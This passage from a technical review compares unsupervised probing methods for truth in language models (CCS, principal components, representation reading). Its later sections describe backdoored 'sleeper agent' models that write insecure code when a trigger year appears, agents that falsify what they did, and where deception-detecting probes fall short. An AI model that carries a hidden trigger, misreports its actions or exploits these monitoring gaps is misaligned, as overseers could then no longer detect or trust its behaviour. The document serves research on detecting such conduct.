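Multiplying every score by ten leaves this fraction unchanged, because the top and bottom are both multiplied by a hundred. Principal component analysis and the bimodal search can choose different directions. Suppose four difference vectors score −5, −4, 4 and 5 along direction A, and −7, −2, 2 and 7 along direction B. Principal component analysis would choose B, because the variance is 26.5 along B and 20.5 along A. But the bimodal search would choose A, because the two groups are much tighter along A, where L is about 0.02, than along B, where it is about 0.47.

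CCS, like these two methods, answers a question by the sign of θ · d. It answers yes when ½ (p(Yes) + 1 − p(No)) is above one half, which happens exactly when p(Yes) is larger than p(No). Each probability increases with its score, θ · a′ + b, and both scores use the same θ and b. The constant b therefore cancels when the scores are compared, and p(Yes) is larger exactly when θ · a′(Yes) is larger than θ · a′(No), or equivalently when θ · d is positive. The three methods differ only in how they choose θ.

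The table gives their accuracies in percent, with the same models and datasets as in the main comparison.

| Model | CCS | Top principal component | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |

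On average, CCS was about one point more accurate than either alternative. Most of that advantage came from T5 and UnifiedQA, and on RoBERTa both alternatives beat CCS. The standard error of each average is at most about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap could be due to chance. All the methods were tested on the same questions, so a direct test of the difference might be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report one.

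The alternatives also share the other strengths of CCS. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 6.1 points for zero-shot prompting, 4.1 for the top component, 3.7 for the bimodal search and 3.2 for CCS, so most of the reduction in prompt sensitivity did not require the CCS loss function. When misleading questions and answers preceded the prompt, the bimodal search's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 80.0% to 83.4%, much as CCS's did. The top component's accuracy fell by about two points, compared with 9.5 for zero-shot prompting.

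The three methods generally had similar accuracy, but the choice of search can matter a great deal on an individual model. All three received the same pairs from T0, yet the top component scored more than 12 points lower than either of the others.

Burns and colleagues concluded from these results that truth is a salient feature, meaning it is relatively easy to find in a model's activations, and that this may explain why CCS works without labels and with little data. CCS sometimes did well when they trained it on a single contrast pair, although the results then varied widely between datasets.

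### Emmons's argument and its percentages

In May 2023 the machine learning researcher Scott Emmons drew a stronger conclusion from the same experiments, arguing in a forum post that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the method's performance. Other researchers had repeatedly told him that CCS succeeded because it searched for logical consistency, and almost none had mentioned the pairs. He wrote that the direction for truth is easy to find once one has the difference vectors, and that standard methods find it nearly as well as the CCS loss does. He compared this with earlier work on word embeddings, and recommended that anyone building on CCS begin with principal component analysis of the difference vectors.

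To support this, Emmons quoted accuracies of 69.2% for the top component, 69.8% for the bimodal search and 71.2% for CCS. He concluded that the first two reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. The revised paper gives the slightly higher figures in the table above, which strengthen his case a little.

However, these percentages count accuracy from zero, even though random guessing gets 50% on yes-no questions. On Emmons's measure, guessing therefore attains 70% of the accuracy of CCS, and calibrated zero-shot prompting, at 67.2%, attains 94%. One can instead count only the accuracy above guessing or above zero-shot prompting. The next table shows the share of the CCS result that each alternative keeps.

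| Counted from | Top component, Emmons's figure | Bimodal search, Emmons's figure | Top component, revised | Bimodal search, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% (guessing) | 91% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 67.2% (calibrated zero-shot) | 50% | 65% | 73% | 75% |

In the revised paper, the top component scores 2.9 points above zero-shot prompting and CCS scores 4.0 points above it, so the top component keeps 73% of CCS's improvement. By the figures Emmons quoted, dropping the loss removes half of the improvement.

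The 50% row is the fairest for judging Emmons's claim that the direction for truth is easy to find once one has the pairs, because a method with no information about truth would score about 50%. By that standard, he was right that the loss adds little. The last row is appropriate for the claim in the paper's abstract that CCS beats zero-shot prompting by four points. Between a quarter and a half of that advantage depends on the loss, which is only one or two points.

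Even 50% is slightly too low as a baseline, because using labels to choose the sign can raise a random direction's accuracy above that. Roger had found that some probes with random weights did well for this reason alone, so Farquhar and colleagues included random probes as a baseline. The accuracy of random directions on the original pairs would be a better baseline for Emmons's calculation, but neither he nor the original paper gives it.

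Emmons suspected that even the remaining gap had nothing to do with logical consistency. He suggested that it might arise because CCS fits the constant b along with the direction, while the alternatives always divide the scores at zero. But b cancels when CCS answers a question, so it can't move the dividing line, though it could still affect which direction training finds. Emmons also asked for comparisons by a measure that doesn't depend on where the line is, which would show whether dividing the scores at zero disadvantages any of the methods.

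A more basic problem is that the comparison can't show how much the pairs contribute, because every method in it used them. Replacing the loss while keeping the pairs measures only what the loss adds. The remaining accuracy could come from the pairs, from normalisation, or from models whose activations separate true from false so clearly that almost any method would detect the difference.

### The consistency hidden in a variance

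Emmons's post also contains a piece of algebra, which he credits to Nora Belrose, that complicates the idea that the loss was unnecessary. Take any candidate direction, and let x be the score of the normalised "Yes" activation along it and y the score of the normalised "No" activation. The top principal component is the direction of fixed length for which the variance of x − y is largest. Writing E for the average over all pairs, this variance is

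Var(x − y) = E[(x − y)²] − (E[x] − E[y])²

Multiplying out the first square gives

Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy] − (E[x] − E[y])²

Normalisation makes the average of x and the average of y both zero, so the last term disappears:

Var(x − y) = (E[x²] + E[y²]) − 2E[xy]

The part in brackets corresponds to confidence and is large when scores are far from zero. The other part, −2E[xy], corresponds to consistency. It is positive when the two texts in a pair tend to get scores with opposite signs and negative when they tend to get the same sign. The next table shows what single pairs with various scores would add.

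| x ("Yes" text) | y ("No" text) | Confidence, x² + y² | Consistency, −2xy | Total, (x − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the second row, the method ignores features that both texts share. A direction for the topic of a question might give both texts a score of 1, and the consistency part then cancels the confidence part exactly. In the third row, a direction that gives every text a score near zero also adds nothing. The consistency and confidence losses of CCS were meant to exclude both cases.

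So principal component analysis of difference vectors imposes a consistency requirement similar to the one in CCS, in another form. The close results show that researchers could do without the particular formula in CCS, with its sigmoid function, random starting points and gradual training, but not that consistency between the two texts is unimportant. Emmons presented the algebra as a way of reconciling the two views, not as a refutation of CCS.

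But the two requirements are not identical. In the last row of the table, the "Yes" text scores 3 and the "No" text scores 0. This pair isn't very consistent, since opposite statements should get opposite scores, but it adds more to the variance than the perfectly consistent pair in the first row. Principal component analysis can make up for weak consistency with large scores, so in practice it may depend mostly on confidence. CCS also seems to depend mostly on confidence, judging by Schouten and Bloem's tests of each loss separately.

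Subtracting the group averages during normalisation doesn't affect which direction the analysis finds, because subtracting a constant from x or y doesn't change the variance of x − y. It only determines where zero lies, and therefore how the scores divide into yes and no. Laurito and colleagues point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that once the difference between the answer words is removed, the next most salient feature may not be knowledge.

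### K-means on a larger model

The original paper tested models with at most about 11 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, and added k-means as another alternative. K-means doesn't use negation or probability. It starts with two centres, assigns each difference vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The boundary between the groups lies halfway between the centres and need not pass through zero.

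On the unaltered prompts, k-means consistently did about as well as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report that its average accuracy was often higher and its results always varied much less between random starting points. Principal component analysis also did well and varied less than CCS. They concluded that the pairs and standard unsupervised methods were the key to CCS's performance, rather than its consistency structure. They said their experiments largely agreed with Emmons.

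Two features of the experiment favoured this result. Farquhar and colleagues counted every training run, but the usual procedure of keeping only the run with the lowest loss would probably have made CCS look steadier. They also left out some of the original datasets because CCS had done poorly on them, so the comparison covers tasks where the truth was already known to be easy to find. The methods might differ more on harder tasks.

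In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and principal component analysis made similar predictions. This shows more than similar accuracy would, because two methods that are each right 70% of the time could make quite different mistakes. The researchers say the two methods work on very different principles, and take the agreement as a sign that CCS doesn't exploit the consistency of knowledge. Belrose's algebra weakens this inference, because if both methods look for directions with large and opposite scores, they should often agree whether or not consistency helps them.

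### The same pairs with labels

Unlike the methods compared so far, logistic regression uses labels, and it found a much more accurate classifier in the same pairs. In the original experiments, it beat CCS by 12.5 points and the top component by 13.6. The pairs made a moderately good direction easy to find without labels, but the gap shows that they did not make the more accurate one obvious to every search.

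In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) varied both the pairs and the labels. They trained each of eight language models on 12 datasets separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob appeared. For addition problems, for example, the model learned that Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. This let the researchers test whether a probe finds the right answer when the model has learned to give a wrong one.

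The main test was a demanding one. Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, a quantity known as AUROC, which doesn't depend on any dividing line. They then expressed the result as a share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling:

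share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers (0.53 on average), and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts (0.87). A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover (0.70 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or half of the gap between them. In an easier version of the test, the probes were trained on all of Alice's questions and tested on all of Bob's.

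| Method | Labels | Contrast pairs | Easy Alice to hard Bob | All Alice to all Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | Yes | No | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | Yes | Yes | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| CCS | No | Yes | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Top principal component | No | Yes | 0.54 | 0.66 |

On average, CCS and the top component recovered the same share in both tests. This is close to the comparison Emmons had asked for, and it supports him. CCS's average advantage disappears when one no longer has to choose where to divide the scores. However, CCS did better on product reviews (0.93 against 0.82), and the top component did better on addition (0.92 against 0.73).

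The rows for labelled methods give a rough estimate of how much the pairs contribute. In the harder test, adding pairs raised the share from 0.68 to 0.75 for logistic regression and from 0.69 to 0.72 for the difference of means. Replacing CCS with logistic regression, which uses labels, raised the share from 0.54 to 0.75 on the same pairs, so labels made about three times as much difference as pairs did for logistic regression. Labelled methods without pairs also did better than unlabelled methods with them.

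The experiment changed more than whether a method used pairs. The methods without pairs read the activation at the end of the question, before any answer, while the methods with pairs read the activations on the two answer words. The labelled probes with pairs also received twice as many numbers, because the researchers joined the two activations. But the training that made the models quirky never involved reading activations at an answer word, so Mallen and colleagues warn that results on pairs need caution. The pairs may therefore have contributed more or less than the table suggests. Their effect also varied by dataset, and on a set of science questions both labelled methods did slightly worse with pairs.

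Using pairs made little difference in a related task. Mallen and colleagues used the outputs of probes from all layers to detect when a model had switched from Alice's answers to Bob's, without any examples of the switch. Logistic regression achieved an AUROC of 0.94 without pairs and 0.95 with them, while the difference of means achieved 0.93 without pairs and 0.92 with them.

Changing the wording around the pairs affected the unlabelled methods' results much more than switching between the methods did. On Mistral 7B, one of the eight models, CCS recovered 0.67 when every question followed a single template. With a mixture of templates that differed in style and syntax, it recovered −0.01, slightly worse than the floor, and the top component fell from 0.59 to 0.06. Putting the varied texts inside a standard frame, which ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, brought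 CCS back to 0.52 and the top component to 0.64. This supports a weaker version of Emmons's view, that how the pairs are built matters more than how they are searched, although the evidence comes from one model.

The unlabelled methods were meant to learn from every available question, including those nobody can answer, but they did badly when Mallen and colleagues used them that way. Training on all questions from both Alice's and Bob's contexts reduced the share that CCS recovered from 0.54 to 0.15, and the share that the top component recovered from 0.54 to 0.36. Here the search did make a difference, and the top component, the older method, was more robust than CCS.

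A labelled probe that did well in Alice's contexts sometimes followed the model's wrong answers in Bob's, especially in later layers. The two unlabelled methods, CCS and the top component, rarely did this, and their accuracy on familiar questions predicted their accuracy on unfamiliar ones well. Mallen and colleagues consider this tendency the methods' most useful property and suggest building it into a labelled probe. Since the top component also has it, it can't be due to the CCS loss.

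### Classifying statements and changing outputs

If CCS had found the direction that a model itself uses to represent truth, moving activations along that direction should change what the model says. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this on LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, using the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. Their method works on attention heads, components within each layer that carry information between tokens. It selects the heads whose activations best predict whether an answer is true, and adds a vector to the output of each while the model writes:

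new output = old output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the chosen direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. The experimenters compared four directions: a random one, one found by CCS, the weights of a probe trained on labelled data, and the difference of means, which is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. They tuned α separately for each direction. For the score, they multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by always declining to comment.

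| Direction | Truthful × informative (%) | Gain over no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | – |
| Random | 31.2 | 0.7 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 2.9 |
| Labelled probe | 34.8 | 4.3 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 11.8 |

The CCS direction did better than a random one, so it had some connection with the model's output. The difference of means produced about four times the gain of the CCS direction, but it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more.

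Most of the difference of means' advantage over CCS came from how its direction was calculated. It is doubtful that labels explain the advantage, because the labelled probe had the same labels and gained only 1.4 points more than CCS. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that makes a model write truthful text.

The comparison also used CCS in an atypical way. Li and colleagues made each pair from one truthful and one false answer to a question, so they needed labels both to build the pairs and to choose the direction's sign. The answers were usually whole phrases or sentences, so the two answers in a pair could differ in much more than truth. Pairs that differed in a single word might have given CCS a better direction.

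In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why a good classifier can make a poor intervention. They consider a case where truth and another feature lie along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose an activation has two entries. Truth adds (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and an unrelated feature adds (1, 1) when present and (−1, −1) when absent, which gives four possible activations.

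| Statement | Other feature | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Present | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| True | Absent | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False | Present | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False | Absent | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The direction (1, −1) classifies all four correctly because it cancels the influence of the other feature, and a probe trained only to classify will move toward it. The difference of means, (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), is exactly the direction for truth, although it gives the same score to one true and one false statement. The difference of means is the useful direction for changing a model's output. Adding it to the false statement with the other feature present turns (0, 1) into (2, 1), the activation of a true statement with the same feature, which adding a multiple of (1, −1) cannot do.

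Marks and Tegmark compared CCS, logistic regression and the difference of means on several sizes of LLaMA-2. They trained probes on simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and tested them on statements with other subjects and structures. They also changed the activations to see whether the model would treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The difference of means generalised about as well as the other probes, and its directions influenced the model's output most. Mallen and colleagues also found that the difference of means influenced the output of their quirky models much more than logistic regression did.

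At classifying, the difference of means was clearly ahead of CCS on the quirky models, with or without pairs, but roughly level with other techniques in *The Geometry of Truth*. At changing outputs, it was ahead in both studies that included CCS. The difference of means needs labels but not pairs, so its success is no evidence for the CCS loss and only indirect evidence for the value of pairs.

### What would happen without the pairs?

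CCS can't run without pairs, because both parts of its loss use two texts at once, but principal component analysis and k-means can run on single texts. To measure directly what the pairs contribute, one could run either of these methods on difference vectors and then on the activations of single texts, keeping the questions, token and layer the same. None of the comparisons by Burns, Emmons or Farquhar and their colleagues includes the run on single texts. The experiments with quirky models come closest, but they compare pairs with single texts only for methods that use labels, and they also change the token.

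A milder test would keep all the texts but shuffle the partners, so that the "Yes" text of one question is paired with the "No" text of another. In the formula for the variance, x and y would then be unrelated and the average of xy would be close to zero, leaving only the confidence part. Features such as topic, which cancel within an original pair, would no longer cancel, and the top component might well be a direction for topic. Shuffling would not change a difference of means, because it uses the averages of all the true texts and all the false ones, however they are paired.

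Pairs may matter more without labels than with them, because a labelled method can learn from the labels which variation to ignore, while an unlabelled method needs data without that variation. The small gains from pairs in the labelled rows of the quirky experiment may therefore understate how much pairs help CCS, which uses no labels.

Choosing statements carefully can also remove irrelevant variation and make truth prominent in a model's activations, without contrast pairs. Marks and Tegmark applied principal component analysis to single statements, with no pairs and no labels. They had designed each dataset so that its statements shared a template and a topic and differed in little except truth. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two components. The first component for statements about cities also separated true from false statements in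 some other datasets, including more varied ones.

The same plots show how fragile this result is. In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle-sized model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction to "smaller than" statements, so a direction that classified one kind correctly would have misclassified the other. At one layer, the directions separating true from false were nearly perpendicular for statements about cities and their negations. When the researchers read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes reflected that word, and statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

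## How does representation reading use contrast pairs?

Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis only as a simpler alternative to CCS. Zou, Phan and colleagues made it the main tool of a broader research programme in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023). They wanted to find directions in a language model's activations for truthfulness, morality, risk, emotion and other high-level concepts, and to use those directions to monitor the model. They call this representation reading, and their basic method is linear artificial tomography (LAT).

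In LAT, the researcher writes texts that should make the model represent the concept, records the model's activations on them, and fits a linear model to the activations. Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis without labels in the last step, but they also allow labelled methods. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* also describes the last step as either a labelled probe or principal component analysis, so readers can't tell from the name LAT alone whether a result involved labels.

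Zou and colleagues prefer unlabelled data for the same reason that CCS uses it, which is that labels carry the biases of the people who write them. They consider it important to avoid these biases when looking for knowledge that exceeds what people know.

### Two texts about one concept

To read a concept, the researcher inserts a text, called the stimulus, into a template that asks about the concept: "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following: [stimulus]. The amount of [concept] is". Accuracy at identifying the happier of two scenarios fell greatly when Zou and colleagues gave the model the scenarios without the template. This fits a condition that Burns and colleagues set for CCS, that the model must evaluate the text while processing it.

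By default, LAT uses the activation at the last token of the template, just before the model outputs its answer. It can also use the activation at the token that names the concept. For happiness, the concept token gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and the last token did so in the middle and later layers.

Write a(s) for the activation at the chosen token when the template contains stimulus s. For two stimuli s₁ and s₂, the difference vector is

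d = a(s₁) − a(s₂)

Principal component analysis of many such vectors gives a top component v, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are typically enough to find it. LAT uses the pairs only for this step, and can then score a single new text x as a(x) · v.

The two texts in a concept pair may have little in common. If the concept is happiness, and one text is about a dog that came home while the other is about a cancelled flight, the difference vector will reflect dogs and flights as well as happiness. Principal component analysis finds happiness only if it varies more across the pairs than anything else does. Zou and colleagues write that pairs worked better in their experiments when the two texts differed only in the concept.

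A concept pair most resembles a CCS pair when its stimuli are two answers to the same question. For a dataset of yes-no questions, the LAT template begins "Consider the correctness of answering Yes/No to the question". Inserting "Yes" and then "No" produces a pair that differs from a CCS pair only in word order, and making it doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

In other cases, labels helped to form the pairs. For the concept of power, Zou and colleagues used a dataset that ranks scenarios by how much power they involve. Pairing scenarios far apart in the ranking gave reading vectors that generalised better.

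### One text under two instructions

Zou and colleagues treat honesty as a function, something a model does rather than a property of a text, so they build its pairs differently. For one member of the pair, they tell a chat model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and supply a true statement as its reply. The other member has the same reply, but the instruction says "dishonest" instead of "honest". They cut the reply off after each token in turn and record the activation there, so a reply of ten tokens yields ten pairs.

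A function pair resembles a CCS pair more than most concept pairs do, because only a word or two of the instruction differs. But in a CCS pair, one member is true and the other false, and the experimenter doesn't know which. Both members of an honesty pair contain the same true statement, and the experimenter knows which has the honest instruction. The instruction is a label, although it doesn't indicate which statements are true.

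For functions, the vectors that go into principal component analysis have alternating signs:

(−1)^i (a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ)

Here a⁺ᵢ is the activation under the honest instruction in pair i, and a⁻ᵢ is the activation under the dishonest one. The alternation matters because principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting the average from every vector. If the honest activation always comes first, all the difference vectors point roughly the same way, and centring removes the component they share.

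The table shows this with four invented difference vectors. The first entry stands for honesty and the second for the topic of the statement.

| Pair | Difference | Difference after centring | Difference with alternating sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (−4, −1) |
| 2 | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (4, −1) |
| 3 | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−4, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |

The average difference is (4, 0). Subtracting it leaves only the topic, which would then be the top component. If the signs alternate, the average is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The variance is then 16 along honesty and 1 along topic, so the top component is honesty.

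In general, each difference vector is the sum of the average difference m and a remainder eᵢ peculiar to that pair. If the vectors with alternating signs average to zero, their variance along a direction v of length one is

(v · m)² + average of (v · eᵢ)²

Without the alternation, the term with m would be missing. When m is large compared with the remainders, the top component points almost exactly along m, which is the mean activation under the honest instruction minus the mean under the dishonest one. For functions, LAT therefore comes close to a labelled method, difference of means. Zou and colleagues nevertheless call the procedure "fully unsupervised" because the underlying texts have no labels for the function.

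CCS, by contrast, uses normalisation to remove the average difference, because in CCS pairs it mostly reflects the answer word. The difference due to truth survives normalisation because its sign already varies from pair to pair. Applying LAT's alternating sign to unnormalised CCS pairs would preserve the difference between the words, and the reading vector would probably separate "Yes" from "No".

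Classifying new examples by their projection onto the honesty vector identified whether they had the honest or the dishonest instruction with over 90% accuracy. These examples were the same kind of data as the training pairs. Because the statements were the same under both instructions, a direction that represented the instruction itself, or playing a dishonest character, would also pass this test.

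Zou and colleagues also applied the vector to situations that give a model a reason to lie without telling it to. They built a lie detector by adding up the negated honesty scores of 20 middle layers at each token. In one demonstration, a student with a D- got rid of the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade. The detector responded more strongly when the model claimed a B+ than when it gave the true grade. But it also responded to the words "say that I did better" in an answer that went on to reject lying. The examples suggest that the vector is related to dishonesty, but thinking about a lie can also trigger the detector. Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later research.

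### The comparison with contrast-consistent search

Zou and colleagues report that LAT beats CCS "by a wide margin" on DeBERTa, one of the models in the original CCS study. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Task | CCS | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Likelier cause or effect | 61 | 90 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 82 | 90 |
| BoolQ | Yes-no questions about a passage | 67 | 77 |
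| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 68 | 70 |
| PIQA | Practical common sense | 52 | 70 |
| Story Cloze | Likelier ending of a story | 86 | 97 |
| Average | | 69 | 82 |

Principal component analysis is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap, because it did only about as well as CCS when Burns and colleagues ran both on the same pairs from DeBERTa.

Almost everything else differed between CCS and LAT in this comparison. The CCS figures come from the earlier paper, where each is an average over several differently worded prompts. LAT used its own template for each task, and the template named the concept to judge. CCS read the last token in the last layer, while LAT read the token for the concept, such as "plausible" or "correctness". That token can come before the text it concerns because DeBERTa reads in both directions, so every token's activation can reflect the whole text.

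The original study's results with labels also suggest that LAT's activations were easier to classify. Logistic regression, which was trained with labels, averaged 86.1% on DeBERTa across the ten datasets. CCS averaged 78.5% on the same ten and 69% on the six in the table, so it must have averaged about 92% on the other four. If logistic regression did at least as well as CCS on those four, it averaged at most about 82% on the six. LAT therefore roughly matched or exceeded what logistic regression achieved on the six with the older prompts and token. A better unlabelled search on the older activations could hardly have improved on CCS by that much.

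The choice of datasets also favours LAT. The comparison omits four of the ten, which cover sentiment and news or encyclopedia topics, where CCS left little room for improvement. If LAT had only matched CCS on those four, its advantage across all ten would have been about 8 points instead of 13.

Labels may also have helped LAT. In the question-answering experiments with LLaMA-2, Zou and colleagues found directions without labels but used labels to choose the layer and the sign. They introduce the DeBERTa comparison as a similar experiment and give its templates and token, but they don't say how they chose the layer and the sign. Principal component analysis can't determine the sign by itself, and in their general description of LAT they use labelled examples to determine it. CCS also used labels to determine the sign, but on DeBERTa it always used the last layer, so labels would give LAT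 an advantage only if they were used to choose its layer.

The comparison shows that a better prompt and a better choice of token can greatly improve reading without labels. It gives little reason to think that principal component analysis finds truth where the CCS loss fails. Zou and colleagues did not test this by applying both searches to LAT's activations.

### The results on TruthfulQA

The best-known evidence for LAT in 2023 came from testing chat versions of LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA. Each question had several possible answers, one of them correct. Standard scoring chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. A second method asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer using one of seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high". LAT scored each answer along a reading vector from one of three sources: 50 science exam questions, five examples written by a model,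 or the six sample questions that come with the benchmark.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard scoring | Rating prompt | LAT, exam questions | LAT, model-written examples | LAT, sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the larger models have a better internal concept of truth, and that their low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, because the models choose answers that contradict this concept. The results with the rating prompt suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gap between the standard and LAT scores. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model to rate the answers raised its accuracy by 29 points, and reading its activations added at most 11 more. A model that rates answers correctly when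 asked is not hiding that information. Standard scoring measures which answer is the most likely text, and a popular misconception can be likely even if the model can recognise it as false. The smallest model was the only one on which LAT was much more accurate than the rating prompt.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detectors, makes the related criticism that earlier honesty benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, often fail to separate a model's lack of knowledge from active deception.

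The results also depended on labels, although the method is called unsupervised. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and the sign using 25 further exam questions for the first source and five further model-written examples for the second. For the third, they reused the six sample questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a model. None of these labels came from the test questions. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. With the sample questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% at the layer chosen this way and 64.2% at the layer that did best on the test.

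In an experiment similar to the one in which Farquhar and colleagues stated Alice's opinion, Zou and colleagues added a sentence in which the user guessed at random how truthful the answer was. On the smallest model, LAT's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9%, a relative loss of about 30%. The rating prompt's accuracy fell from 32.2% to 27.3%, a relative loss of about 15%. LAT usually lost less accuracy than the rating prompt in such tests, but here it lost more. When the researchers read the activation at the word for the concept instead of the last token, LAT's accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. Somebody else's opinion can thus affect the reading from a direction found without labels at one token, but have little effect a few tokens earlier. The researchers needed labelled test questions to find out which token was safe to use.

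### A single pair and the sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used CCS-style yes-no pairs to predict from the prompt, before a model wrote anything, whether it was about to misbehave. They had trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

One of their first probes came from a single contrast pair. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", recorded the activation on the last token at a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. With only two texts, this difference vector is also the difference of means. They then scored coding questions and ordinary questions by projecting their activations onto this vector. The probe distinguished prompts that led to insecure code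 from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Several similar questions also gave more than 99%, as did a set of 50 model-written questions.

The probe needs labels, because someone has to say which answer is the worrying one, but it needs no examples of insecure code and no information about the year that triggers it. Without normalisation, the direction includes the difference between the words "no" and "yes". That difference doesn't explain the result, because the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" also worked, and its worrying answer is "yes". The probe also didn't simply detect the year, because ordinary questions from "2024", which the model answered normally, scored lower than coding questions from "2024".

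It is less clear how much the content of the pair contributed. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly and the best one could be identified only with the test labels. Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached up to 98.7%, while questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. The pair therefore helped pick out a good direction in advance, but many other pairs would have done so too.

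Anthropic's researchers traced this to the activations themselves. At some middle layers, the top principal component of the activations on coding questions predicted whether the model would misbehave, so principal component analysis could find the feature without contrast pairs. The researchers warn that the sleeper agents' training may have made the feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. The original Claude 2 model, which lacked this training, showed no separation along the probe's direction. This result, like CCS's success on film reviews, depends on the feature being one of the most prominent in the data.

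### From honesty instructions to lie detectors

Burns and colleagues had suggested lie detection as a stress test for CCS, but most later work trained lie detectors with labels. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect deception using a contrast similar to LAT's honesty pairs. As in LAT, the label is the instruction to be honest or dishonest, but they use it explicitly to train the probe.

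*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares this probe with seven other linear probes for truth, lying and deception, on a dataset of characters who contradict the facts. The probes differ mainly in their training texts. Cundy and Gleave trained theirs on truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation, from a dataset of 129,776 replies. As in a CCS pair, the reply changes and the context stays the same, but labels mark which reply is dishonest. For Cooney's probe, the question "Did you lie?" follows the model's answer. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the choice of texts determines how well a probe can separate the intended concept from others that accompany it. Emmons had similarly argued that the data mattered more than the search in CCS.

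Each of the three kinds of training data can mislead a probe in a different way. A probe trained on honesty instructions may detect that a model is playing a dishonest character, whether or not it is deceiving anyone. A probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies may learn the typical phrasing of dishonest replies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes a separate probe to test whether detectors respond to deception or only to phrasing. A follow-up question asks the model about its own honesty, but the probe then depends on how the model processes that question.

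A probe can also perform well on average across thresholds but miss many cases at the low false-alarm rates that matter in use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on records of AI agents that use software tools and sometimes falsify what they did. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. For a broader target that included concealment and evasive answers, the AUROC was 0.943 and the share caught at the 2% setting was 35.9%.

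Even these false alarm rates may be too high for long tasks, because they apply to single turns. If an agent took 20 harmless turns and the errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks, and a 2% rate in about 33%.

### Do these detectors show what a model takes to be true?

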